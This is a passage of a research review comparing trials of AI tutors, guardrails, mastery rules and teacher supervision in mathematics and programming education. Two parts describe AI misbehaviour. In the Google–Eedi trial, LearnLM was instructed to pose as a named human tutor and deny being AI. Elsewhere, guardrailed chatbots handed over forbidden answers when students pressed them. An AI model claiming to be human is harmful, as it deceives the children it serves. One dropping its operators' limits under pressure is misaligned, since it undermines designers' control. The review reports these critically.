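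People made most of the decisions that might look like the software's. They fixed the order of topics, teaching assistants checked the problems, and the researchers chose the 60%, 40% and 20% cut-offs by hand after a pilot study. The software only estimated each student's level and applied the researchers' view of what should come next. It never learned from exam results which sequences worked best. In simulations, it scored 0.94 out of 1 and a fixed order scored 0.58, but the score measured agreement with the researchers' view, so the software was almost certain to score higher. Removing what the language model had learned from students' earlier work lowered the score only to 0.935.

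The exam is much better evidence because outside graders marked it and students wrote it by hand in two hours, with no digital devices, so it tested what they could do without AI. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher after adjustments for background, school and grade, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. In unadjusted marks, the adaptive group averaged about 35 out of 100 and the fixed-order group about 32.

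Chung and colleagues say that, by some estimates, the gain equals six to nine months of schooling. That conversion assumes students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a year, a rate that doesn't come from Python courses. The difference in marks is a better guide to the size of the gain.

The result also depends on which students the analysis includes. Of the 1,047 who enrolled, 94 had no exam result and 29 were flagged for cheating, and the researchers excluded both groups, as they had planned in advance. They also left out 154 final-year students, whose accelerated course was about half over before the adaptive software started working. That is a sensible reason, but with those students included, the unadjusted gain falls from 0.156 to 0.116 SD and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

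Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. This fits the idea that a fixed order suits some students but not others, though the difference between these two groups of students was only marginally significant. Students in both arms of the trial completed about the same number of problems, but those in the adaptive arm spent more time on them, made more attempts and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. In a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for nearly all of the gain, but the trial did not randomly assign engagement, so this explanation is less certain than the gain itself.

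The adaptive group may have done better simply because it got harder problems. In the researchers' simulations, nine of the 15 problems in the fixed order were easy, while the adaptive software gave mostly very hard ones. In the actual trial, the adaptive group also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation with pilot data in which difficulty was random, but those data cover just 28 students. The pilot's estimate of the benefit of harder problems was positive but very uncertain. A fixed order that reached hard problems sooner might have produced much of the gain, and a school could try that without letting software make any decisions.

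The trial's most important limitation for the question of authority is that it compared the software only with a fixed list. Neither teachers who knew the students nor the students themselves chose the order in either group. The trial gives decent evidence that this software's choices work better than giving everyone the same gentle sequence, but it doesn't show that software chooses better than a teacher or a learner would.

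### Software against experts and learners

A few smaller experiments do make those comparisons. In Chung and colleagues' table of earlier work, two studies by Clément and colleagues compared an algorithm with a human expert in primary school mathematics. The first, with 400 pupils aged seven and eight, had mixed results, and the second, with 265 second-graders, favoured the algorithm. But an expert who plans a sequence in advance doesn't know the particular children, as a class teacher does. The same table includes a study of 1,987 Amazon employees learning linear algebra, in which software that chose the activities produced better test scores than self-direction. They were adults at work, so the result is weak evidence about Jonas.

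The table also lists four trials that compared adaptive software with an order of rising or recurring difficulty, and none found a significant difference in test scores. Three had fewer than 100 pupils and the other had 212. Detecting a gain of 0.15 SD reliably takes well over 1,000 pupils, so these trials could easily have missed one as large as Taipei's. The Taipei trial was also somewhat small for an effect of that size. Significant results from such trials tend to overstate the true effect, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gain.

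In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) randomly assigned 89 American undergraduates in a statistics course to adaptive, fixed or learner-directed practice with an AI over seven weeks. In the adaptive version, the AI chose questions based on the student's earlier answers. In the fixed version, everyone got the same questions in the same order. In the learner-directed version, students asked the AI whatever they liked. All groups had the same number of sessions, and two raters read the session logs to judge how seriously students had engaged.

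| Who or what set the practice | Final test, out of 100 | Engagement, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, adapting to the student | 78 | 0.85 |
| A fixed list of questions | 75 | 0.74 |
| The student | 67 | 0.49 |

The adaptive group clearly beat the learner-directed group, but its lead over the fixed group could easily be due to chance. The fixed group also did this well without any feedback on its answers, which makes the benefit of adapting look even smaller.

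This is some of the best evidence against leaving practice entirely to students who have a chatbot, but the groups differed in more than who directed the practice. Students in the adaptive and fixed groups had to recall the material and answer questions, and recall is known to improve memory. Those in the learner-directed group could ask for an explanation and read it instead. A fourth group that had to answer questions but could choose which ones would have shown whether the problem was the students' choices or the lack of questions.

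### A mastery rule against the pupil's own decision

The trial closest to Jonas's situation on Tuesday, when he wanted to move on to ratios, took place in schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in March 2026. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, studied more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 who used a mathematics program called NUMI for one lesson of about 50 minutes and took a short test a week later.

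Half the pupils worked under a mastery rule, which required them to spend at least a minute on the video and then answer three questions in a row correctly before they could go on to the next part. The others could skip the video, and after three questions the program showed them how many they had got right and let them choose whether to continue or move on.

Independently of this, half the pupils had an AI tutor that gave a hint about the first step and guided them through their mistakes. The other half saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned each pupil one of two topics and tested everyone on both, so they could separate learning from general ability at tests.

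Among pupils without the AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three questions right in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. It also led pupils to answer 4.6 more questions on average and spend nearly seven minutes longer on the exercise. A week later, they did no better than pupils who had been free to move on. Practice had helped a little, since pupils did better on the topic they had practised than on the other one, but the extra practice the rule required had no detectable benefit.

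Part of the reason may be that pupils got only about a quarter of the extra questions right. The rule added 4.6 questions but only 1.2 correct answers. Pupils are also more likely to pass a streak-based rule by luck the longer they keep trying. A pupil with a constant 50% chance of getting each question right will get three in a row after 14 questions on average, without having learned anything. Oreopoulos and colleagues mention lucky streaks, repeated exposure to similar problems and forgetting as possible explanations, but they cannot distinguish between these with their experiment.

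Mastery rules may still be useful. Earlier reviews, cited in the same paper, found that mastery-based teaching can raise achievement on average, and one lesson followed by a four-question test is a limited trial of an approach meant to work over months. But the result fits the ALEKS experiment, in which a stricter threshold took more time and improved later answers only slightly. It also weakens the case for making the rule compulsory, because letting pupils decide when to move on saved time in this lesson and did them no measurable harm.

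Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but they took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the delayed test because it covers only pupils who made mistakes, and the AI affected who made them. On the delayed test, 40.2% of pupils with the AI correctly answered the question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those under the same rule without it. There was essentially no difference on the matching question from the topic they had not practised.

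This gain is small, and Oreopoulos and colleagues call it marginally significant. If the gain is real, it suggests that holding pupils back is more useful when they get good help in the meantime, and that simply assigning more of the same questions may achieve very little. But pupils with the AI worked more slowly and reached less of the later material.

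## Experiments on who controls hints and answers

Someone has to control the help a pupil gets, regardless of who sets the pace of practice. A tutor can wait for the pupil to ask, offer help unprompted, require the pupil to try first, or refuse to give answers at all, and each policy leaves the pupil with a different amount of control.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who both worked on Cognitive Tutor, named the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. Too little help can leave a student stuck, while too much can replace the thinking the student needs to do to learn, as Chen, Judicke and colleagues summarise it in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026).

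Suppose Jonas adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. An older AI tutor would typically offer him three increasingly specific hints. The first points him to the denominators. The second gives the rule that fractions need a common denominator before he can add them. The third gives the step, 3/6 + 2/6. Researchers usually call this last kind a bottom-out hint, the term used in *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026).

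A student who corrects a mistake after the first hint has done most of the problem alone. One who clicks through three hints in two seconds has copied a line from the last one. But if the tutor has no third hint, a student who doesn't know how to find a common denominator may be stuck until class ends.

### Teaching pupils when to ask

Many older tutoring programs had a hint button that students could press whenever they chose. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which students learned less if they went straight to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, and barely read the others.

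Aleven, Ido Roll and colleagues tried to fix this without taking away the hint button. Their Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry version of Cognitive Tutor, compared each pupil's actions with a model of sensible help-seeking. It suggested asking for a hint when a pupil kept guessing at an unfamiliar step, and slowing down to read the hints when a pupil raced through them. The pupil still decided what to do.

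Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) reported two classroom experiments, with 58 and 67 pupils, in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*. Pupils made fewer help-seeking errors while the Help Tutor was running. The second experiment added self-assessment practice and lessons on when to ask for help, and its pupils kept their better habits on new geometry topics for a month after the researchers switched the support off. However, the pupils did not learn more geometry. Better help-seeking habits may take more than a few weeks to improve learning, or the hints may not have helped much even when pupils asked for them at the right time.

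### How to test for dependence

Measuring dependence requires giving all learners the same test without help, because practice scores include the effect of the help. Help has created dependence if the learners who had it do worse, or no better, than those who never had it.

Chen and colleagues studied 153 undergraduates in an American university course on writing mathematical proofs, randomly giving about half of them early access to an AI system with a chatbot and a tool that commented on draft proofs. While only those students had access, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the others'. On the next exam, taken without AI, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

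Once everybody had access, every extra 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about three points lower. Use of the commenting tool, which responded only after the student submitted an attempt, showed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that schools and universities shouldn't use an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because students chose how much to use each tool. Those with less confidence in their own ability used the chatbot more, so heavy users may already have been struggling. The randomised part of the study can't isolate the chatbot's effect either, because students received both tools together.

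### An open chatbot and a guarded one in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of dependence on AI in a school. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method and the scores. The trial ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, with most pupils aged 14 to 17. The main analysis covers 839 pupils.

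Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without laptops or books. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Control classes had their notes and textbook. A second group also had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and followed the pupil's instructions. A third group had the same model with guardrails. The researchers instructed it to ask for the pupil's own work first, to begin with as little help as possible and never to give the full solution. Their instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

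| Practice with | Practice score, out of 100 | Unaided exam, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The chatbot scores are the control average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot, after adjusting for earlier grades and other differences.)

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 points from a low base, or about 0.2 SD, which is substantial for help that was supposed to teach. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores unchanged. The margin of error for its effect on the exam runs from about three points worse to two points better, so it probably had no large benefit there. By the test for dependence, the guarded tutor also produced dependence, but in a milder form.

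Pupils scored 64.5 when practising with the tutor and about half that on similar problems shortly afterwards. Software that treated the assisted answers as evidence of mastery would have moved many pupils on too early.

Bastani and colleagues argue that the open chatbot did more harm by letting pupils copy answers than by giving bad advice. Pupils' most common message was a request for the answer. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its errors in reasoning lowered practice scores without detectably affecting scores on the matching exam problems.

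The study's estimated exam loss was 3.5 points on problems where the chatbot made no errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so an open chatbot might do somewhat less harm today. But it might instead do more, because students who copied its answers would nearly always be right.

The trial is strong evidence against giving pupils this age unlimited answers during practice, but weaker evidence for withholding them, because the guarded tutor, unlike the open one, both held back solutions and had teachers' notes on every problem. A fourth group, whose tutor had the notes but could give answers, would have shown how much each difference mattered. The guarded tutor's own authority was also modest, since teachers and researchers had decided beforehand what a stuck pupil should hear and left the wording and timing to the model.

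### Trials that complicate the case for withholding

Cao and colleagues got the opposite result from what looks like the opposite experiment. They taught 199 American college students, recruited online and with an average age of 32, a principle for combining words and pictures in lessons. The students worked through 13 tasks with feedback from GPT-5. After a first wrong answer, half of them got encouragement and a hint, and they saw the correct answer only if they kept struggling. The rest saw the correct answer and an explanation as soon as they submitted a response.

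After adjusting for what students knew at the start, those who got immediate answers averaged 11.24 out of 20 on a test right after practice, and those who got hints first averaged 10.40. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups practised for about half an hour. Students who got hints first submitted three or more answers on more of the tasks. Those who did this frequently tended to score lower, which may mean they were guessing.

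Two features of the design limit what this result shows about withholding answers. Both groups had to try the task before they could see an answer, whereas pupils with the open chatbot in Turkey could ask for one straight away. Also, when students answered correctly, those in the immediate group still got an explanation, while those in the hints-first group got praise and some advice. The immediate group therefore probably read more explanations, which alone could account for a difference of 0.84 of a point.

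Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested unrestricted access to AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later.

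Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher on the second (0.21 SD). The first test had only five questions, so the gain is about a third of a question per student. Still, unrestricted access to a chatbot did not lower these students' scores, and the one-week delay was longer than in most trials of this kind.

How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later. The comparison is only suggestive, because students chose how to use the AI and the 9% group was only a handful of people.

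Other researchers have varied when learners can use the AI. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026), 105 university students in Spain, aged 18 to 39, read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. One group could use a chatbot throughout, another could not use it at all, and a program decided when to unlock it for the third.

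The researchers had trained the program on simulated students by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. They rewarded it for unlocking the chatbot after a student had struggled and penalised it for doing so early. As in Taipei, the software applied its designers' theory of learning.

Later in the same session, after a group drawing activity meant to clear short-term memory, everyone took an unaided test marked out of eight. Students with rationed access averaged 5.11, those with open access 4.03, and those with no AI 5.25. Rationing clearly beat open access but didn't raise scores compared with a ban. Students with open access sent an average of 11 requests to the chatbot, while those with rationed access averaged between two and three. In the rationed group, 43% never used the chatbot, so the program may have helped mostly by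 blocking access to it.

Even the gap between rationed and open access calls for caution. The experimenters strongly encouraged students to use the AI whenever it was available, which probably led to more copying than usual. They also put everyone in a session under the same condition and ran only nine sessions. Anything unusual about one session, such as a noisy room, could shift a whole group's average, yet the analysis treats the students as independent of one another.

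A German experiment by Fischer and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues, suggests the opposite. The researchers gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study economics with a chatbot, with a chatbot available only after ten minutes, or with a textbook alone. Students with unrestricted access did best, and those who had to wait still did better than those with only the textbook. In such a short session, though, the delay removed a large part of students' time with the chatbot.

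*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to make students try a task before they see AI help. In an American data science course, 97 graduate students (average age about 31) looked at faulty programs and wrote hints for an imagined classmate. Some worked alone, some could call up an AI-written hint at any time, and some had to write their own hint first, then saw the AI's and revised their own.

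Students who tried first and then revised wrote better hints than those who worked alone. On a test at the end of the four-week course, they averaged 5.67 out of 10, compared with 5.70 for students without AI and 4.75 for students who could use the AI whenever they liked. None of these differences is statistically significant. But the analysis includes only 55 students, and a gap of nearly a point is about half a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage from help on demand.

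In their study, when the AI's hint missed a mistake, most students who had seen the hint missed the mistake too, even an obvious one such as rounding a number after being told not to. This is worrying for anyone who counts on learners to check an AI's help.

None of these trials tested whether the tutor or the learner should start the conversation. Rai and colleagues compared unprompted hints with requested ones. According to Walker and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in progress among 90 university beginners in programming. A sample that small can rule out only a large effect, but there is no sign yet that tutoring software needs the power to interrupt.

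### Whether learners can judge the help they get

Pupils mostly don't seem to notice when help is failing them, so letting them control it may not be safe. In the Turkish trial, pupils who had used the open chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Pupils with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have otherwise, but they hadn't. In another trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or both. Pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, though they understood and remembered least when they used it alone.

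Students who misjudge what helps them learn don't always favour easy answers. In Cao and colleagues' study, students found the hints-first feedback more encouraging and better for their independence, but learned less from it. So a school can't choose the more effective kind of feedback by asking pupils which they like. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study are a partial exception. Those who had used AI predicted its average effect on test scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it expected too large an effect.

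### A tutor that raises and lowers its help

Guardrails usually limit what a tutor may reveal, but they don't specify what the tutor should do when a pupil is still stuck after the fifth hint. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports finding no earlier study of whether help from a tutor with guardrails changes as a student stays stuck.

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a programming tutor around that problem. Human tutors' old rule for it is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. Hou and colleagues separate how much of the work the tutor does from how much the learner has to decide. Their tutor may write a whole program, but only after asking the learner to make the decisions the program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount.

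For each decision, the tutor climbs a ladder:

1. It names the decision and says where to look for what the learner needs.
2. It asks again, with a specific hint.
3. It offers a contrasting case for the learner to compare, and may do this more than once.
4. It gives up on that one decision, supplies the answer and carries on.

If r is the current rung, the rule after each message from the learner is:

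- the learner makes use of the help: r returns to 1
- the tutor has given help and the learner hasn't used it: r rises by 1
- otherwise: r stays the same

A stuck learner always gets unstuck eventually, and one who starts making progress again returns immediately to the lightest help. Repeated demands for the answer move the learner up through the same levels of help, so insisting doesn't let them skip ahead.

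Hou and colleagues compared this adaptive tutor with one that answered and wrote code whenever the learner asked, and another that only asked questions and was told never to give the answer. Each of 131 adults did three Python tasks, one with each tutor. The adaptive tutor required as much thinking as the question-only tutor and frustrated learners less. It supplied pieces of work, such as code, twice as often as the tutor that answered on request. Learners felt about the same mental load with all three.

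The hard part was telling when a learner had succeeded. Learners often ignored the tutor's question, fixed the program without replying or wrote about something else. Hou and colleagues reviewed more than 500 occasions on which the tutor had reduced its help. They found that the reduction lasted when the learner's message dealt with the decision in question, even if the message was shallow.

The adaptive tutor gave away the full answer in one in 16 sessions, while the question-only tutor, which was never supposed to, did so in one in six. Chen and colleagues show how this can happen. Their chatbot was also instructed not to give final answers, but when a student ignored its questions and kept demanding the solution, it supplied a more explicit step each time. Language models don't always follow their instructions, so a persistent student can take back some of the control that the designers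 meant to keep. Some students also switch guardrails off where the software allows it.

This looks like the most sensible answer to the assistance dilemma so far, but it is still theoretical. Hou and colleagues set out to compare how much thinking was demanded of learners, how much work they delegated and how frustrated they were. These comparisons don't measure what a learner can do a week later without the tutor, and a tutor can be less frustrating without teaching more.

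### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Learners | When they could get the AI's answers or hints | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 pupils in grades 9 to 11 | Answers at any time; hints only; or no AI | Same 90-minute session |
| Cao and colleagues | 199 college students, average age 32 | Answer after one try; or hint first, answer later | Straight after practice |
| Rotter and colleagues | 105 university students aged 18 to 39 | At any time; when software allowed it; or never | Same session, after a drawing activity |
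| Singh and colleagues | 97 graduate students, average age about 31 (55 in the test analysis) | At any time; after their own attempt; or never | End of a four-week course |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | At any time; or never | Straight after, and about a week later |

Much of the disagreement shrinks once we distinguish giving the answer before an attempt from giving it afterwards. The Turkish pupils and the Spanish students with open access could get an answer without trying, and both groups did badly. Cao and colleagues' students had to commit to an answer first, and a quick answer then worked well for them. A wrong attempt shows learners what they don't know, which gives them a reason to read the explanation. Contractor and Reyes's result fits this pattern less well, since their students could ask anything at any time and still gained.

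This may be because the tests measured different things. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts, and a chatbot's explanation of carbon capture contains what a student needs to remember. The Turkish exam required pupils to solve problems, and reading a solution is a poor substitute for practising. Cao and colleagues' test also fits this explanation, because it was mostly multiple choice and repeated the questions students had seen before practising.

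The quality of the help varied just as much. The Turkish tutor's hints drew on teachers' knowledge of where pupils go wrong, while a language model wrote Cao and colleagues' hints from general instructions. Generated help can be good. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people learning mathematics, those who got ChatGPT's help gained 17%, compared with about 2% for those without help. Answers vary in quality too. In a trial with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, also included in Walker and colleagues' review, Blasco and Charisi found that students performed better with a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution.

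It also matters whether students eventually see the answer. Rotter and colleagues base their design on research into productive failure, in which students learn more from a lesson if they have struggled with the problem beforehand. But as Hou and colleagues point out, the struggle helps only if something afterwards connects the students' attempts. A pupil who stayed stuck with the Turkish tutor went into the exam without having seen a full solution, which may be why the tutor's hints had no measurable benefit.

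Time is another difference. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit, and the groups spent equally long on average. Outside an experiment, students may use AI to finish sooner. In Barcaui's trial with 85 Brazilian undergraduates, which Walker and colleagues also summarise, students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation, while the others spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT users did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Jonas, doing homework on a sunny afternoon, may also use AI to finish sooner, so his situation is more like that of the Brazilian students than the American ones.

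Most of the newer evidence comes from adults, many of them volunteers or paid participants, and the Turkish trial is the only one in the table with school pupils. Adults may be better than pupils at using a chatbot to understand a problem rather than just to get it done. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from schools. British pupils did well with an AI tutor, although human tutors supervised it.

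In the Tennessee trial, whose pupils were Jonas's age, Oreopoulos and colleagues also found no significant overall difference a week later between the AI tutor's guidance and a worked solution shown after a wrong answer. Since the worked solution was also quicker, a school setting up Jonas's tutor has a reasonable case for making him try before he sees any answer, but a much weaker case for withholding it once he has made a real attempt.

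## Experiments with teachers and tutors supervising the AI

In most of the trials so far, the software or the pupil controlled the help, and teachers had little involvement. Other experiments put an adult in charge of some of the help. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Stanford University, ranks these arrangements by how much contact pupils have with a human tutor, and concludes that there is less evidence for those with less contact.

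How much contact adults have with pupils is separate from how much control they have over the AI. An adult can sit beside a pupil for the whole session and have no say in what the AI teaches, or approve every message without the pupil knowing that the AI wrote it. In these experiments, the adults with the most control are tutors who write their own messages with AI advice, and those with the least only encourage pupils to log on.

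### Advice that a tutor can ignore

Tutor CoPilot is a button in an online tutor's chat window. When the tutor presses it, the program sends the last ten messages, with names removed, to GPT-4, which returns three possible replies. Each follows a different teaching strategy, such as simplifying the question or giving a worked example. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for others or ignore them all, and the pupil sees only what the tutor sends.

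*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the button in spring 2024 with 783 tutors from an online tutoring company. The tutors taught mathematics to 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 in a southern American school district. About half the tutors, chosen at random, got the button. Pupils worked with whichever tutor was free, so a pupil could have a tutor with the button one day and one without it the next.

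Pupils had to pass a short test in each lesson before they could start the next, so the company's mastery rule had already set the pacing. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the button and 62% of sessions with tutors who did not. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the button and 56% without it. Weaker tutors with the button did about as well as stronger tutors without it, and the best tutors gained little from it.

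Tutors pressed the button in only 29% of the sessions where they had it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points in those sessions. This figure is less certain than the four-point overall gain, because it assumes that having the button made no difference when nobody pressed it. Tutors with the button also received extra training in how to use it, which may have changed how they taught in sessions where they didn't press it.

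In their messages, tutors with the button asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. In interviews, some tutors complained that the suggestions were too advanced for the pupil's grade and that they had to simplify them, which no one would have done if the pupil had been chatting directly with the same model.

The researchers found no significant effect on end-of-year mathematics tests, but they could easily have missed a small benefit because few pupils had spent much time with tutors who had the button. They project a gain of 0.024 SD from a full year of use, and calculate that a trial would need about 16,000 pupils to confirm it. The gain is very small, but the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

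### Approval of every message

In another arrangement, the AI writes each message and a human approves it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of this by Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

The platform gave pupils multiple-choice questions and offered help when they got the first question on a topic wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint that matched their wrong answer. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether the tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching, drafted them. The tutor could approve, edit or replace each draft, and had to be willing to send the result as their own.

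| Help after a wrong answer | Right on retrying the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

(These figures adjust for pupils' earlier performance.)

On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM session than after a session with a human tutor alone. The margin of error runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the lead could be due to chance, although the researchers put the probability that it is real at 93.6%. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the same 74 pupils took part in hundreds of sessions and the analysis does not appear to account for this. Pupils answered the next topic's question on the same day, so the result does not show what they remembered later.

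The supervisors left 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts untouched, or 76.4% if we include drafts where they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to change or delete an emoji. The most common reason for edits was the pace of the conversation, which accounted for 44.3% of them. LearnLM tended to keep questioning pupils who already had the right answer. In one case, it asked a pupil to explain why the answer was correct, and the tutor replaced the question with a one-sentence explanation. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this problem, and one described pupils getting frustrated and losing all interest in the question.

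Another third of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and about a fifth changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

The edits for pace show that tutors used their authority mainly to decide when a pupil had done enough. They may have been right, since a bored thirteen-year-old learns little from a sixth question, but the trial didn't test those decisions. They may also have stopped too soon, because explaining an answer can teach a pupil something and tutors were under pressure to attend to other chats.

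A typical session had about eight messages, so the supervisor changed roughly two of them. No pupil used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial provides no evidence of how well it would have taught alone. Without one, pupils might have given up in frustration or might have learned more from the extra questions. The good results came from a qualified teacher working with an AI, and a school that buys only the AI has no reason to expect the same.

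### What pupils knew about who was writing

When the pupils agreed to take part, the researchers told them that their tutors might rely on AI support. But during a chat, the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages, and pupils could not tell.

LearnLM's instructions gave it a tutor's name, such as Claire, and told it not to let pupils know it was a bot and not to use the words "bot" or "AI". The sample replies to rude pupils included one telling them they were speaking to a real person.

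The identical screens helped make the comparison fair, since pupils couldn't treat the AI's messages differently. But the AI's claim to be a real person is defensible only while a supervisor reads every message before it goes out. If a school kept these instructions and removed the supervisor to save money, children would be told a lie.

### Software that directs human attention

While a class works with an AI tutor, the teacher can choose which pupils to visit. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2018) tested Lumilo, a mixed-reality tool that draws the teacher's attention to pupils who seem to need help. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers spent more of their effort on struggling pupils, and that pupils scored significantly higher afterwards than those in classes run as usual.

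Teachers can ignore such alerts, but a teacher with 25 pupils and no other quick way to see who is stuck will probably follow most of them. The alerts can also miss the AI tutor's own mistakes. If the tutor has set Jonas's level too low, his good scores trigger no alert, and the teacher who might have noticed the mistake helps another pupil instead.

Gurung and colleagues instead used a simple rule to direct human help. Their study followed 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at an American middle school. In the autumn, pupils practised mathematics with IXL, an adaptive program. In the spring, remote human tutors joined them by video twice a week. Tutors checked on pupils who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test, with about four pupils per tutor. Pupils above the median had to ask for help, with about ten pupils per tutor.

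After the tutors arrived, pupils near the median practised for 25% longer and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their progress on a standardised test rose by 61% of the amount normally expected for the period. The expected progress was only three or four points, so the improvement was about two points, on a test where the standard deviation within a grade was 13 to 18 points. Across the whole sample, the rise was 26% of expected progress, which could be due to chance. Every pupil got human help in the spring, so anything else that changed after the autumn could also have contributed.

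For pupils right at the median, it made no detectable difference whether the tutor approached them or waited. Pupils further below the median seemed to benefit more when tutors approached them, but this could be chance. These pupils also got more of a tutor's time, about 7.5 minutes per session compared with one to three, so the study can't separate the benefit of a tutor starting the conversation from the benefit of a longer one.

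Bhatt and colleagues used a timetable to allocate tutors' time, without judging pupils' needs. Each tutor had four pupils, taught two of them while the other two worked with an AI tutor, and swapped the next day. According to Gurung and colleagues, this raised state test results by 0.23 SD compared with usual schooling. Continuous human tutoring had raised them by 0.26 SD in an earlier trial, but the timetable cost 30% less. These results come from separate trials, but they suggest that some human time matters more than having software decide exactly who gets it.

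### Adults who only encourage pupils

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with American pupils in grades 1 to 5, one in after-school programmes and one during the school day. Some pupils worked with the AI by themselves. Others joined a small group with a human tutor, who checked in with them, helped with technical problems and kept them working, but did not teach reading and had no control over the teaching. In the second trial, the human tutors were middle school pupils who did well in English.

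The software's provider says that pupils typically begin to benefit after 30 minutes of use a week. Pupils working alone averaged about two minutes a week in the first trial and five in the second, even though the schools had set aside time. Only 61% of them in the first trial and 53% in the second ever used the software. A human tutor increased use by about one minute a week in the first trial and 4.4 in the second, despite spending half of each session on other things. Pupils with a tutor also read 71% to 80% more stories.

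Their reading test scores did not improve, which is unsurprising because the extra use came to about 22 minutes over the first trial and 98 minutes over the second. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that the pupils never came close to using the AI enough to test whether it could teach them.

These results show that pupils have the authority not to take part, whatever the designers intend. Pupils who used the software were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education services. Leaving the decision to pupils therefore meant that those with the most to gain were the least likely to practise. But adults strongly influence this decision. In a study of 181,000 pupils on a mathematics platform, cited by the National Student Support Accelerator, differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation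 in use.

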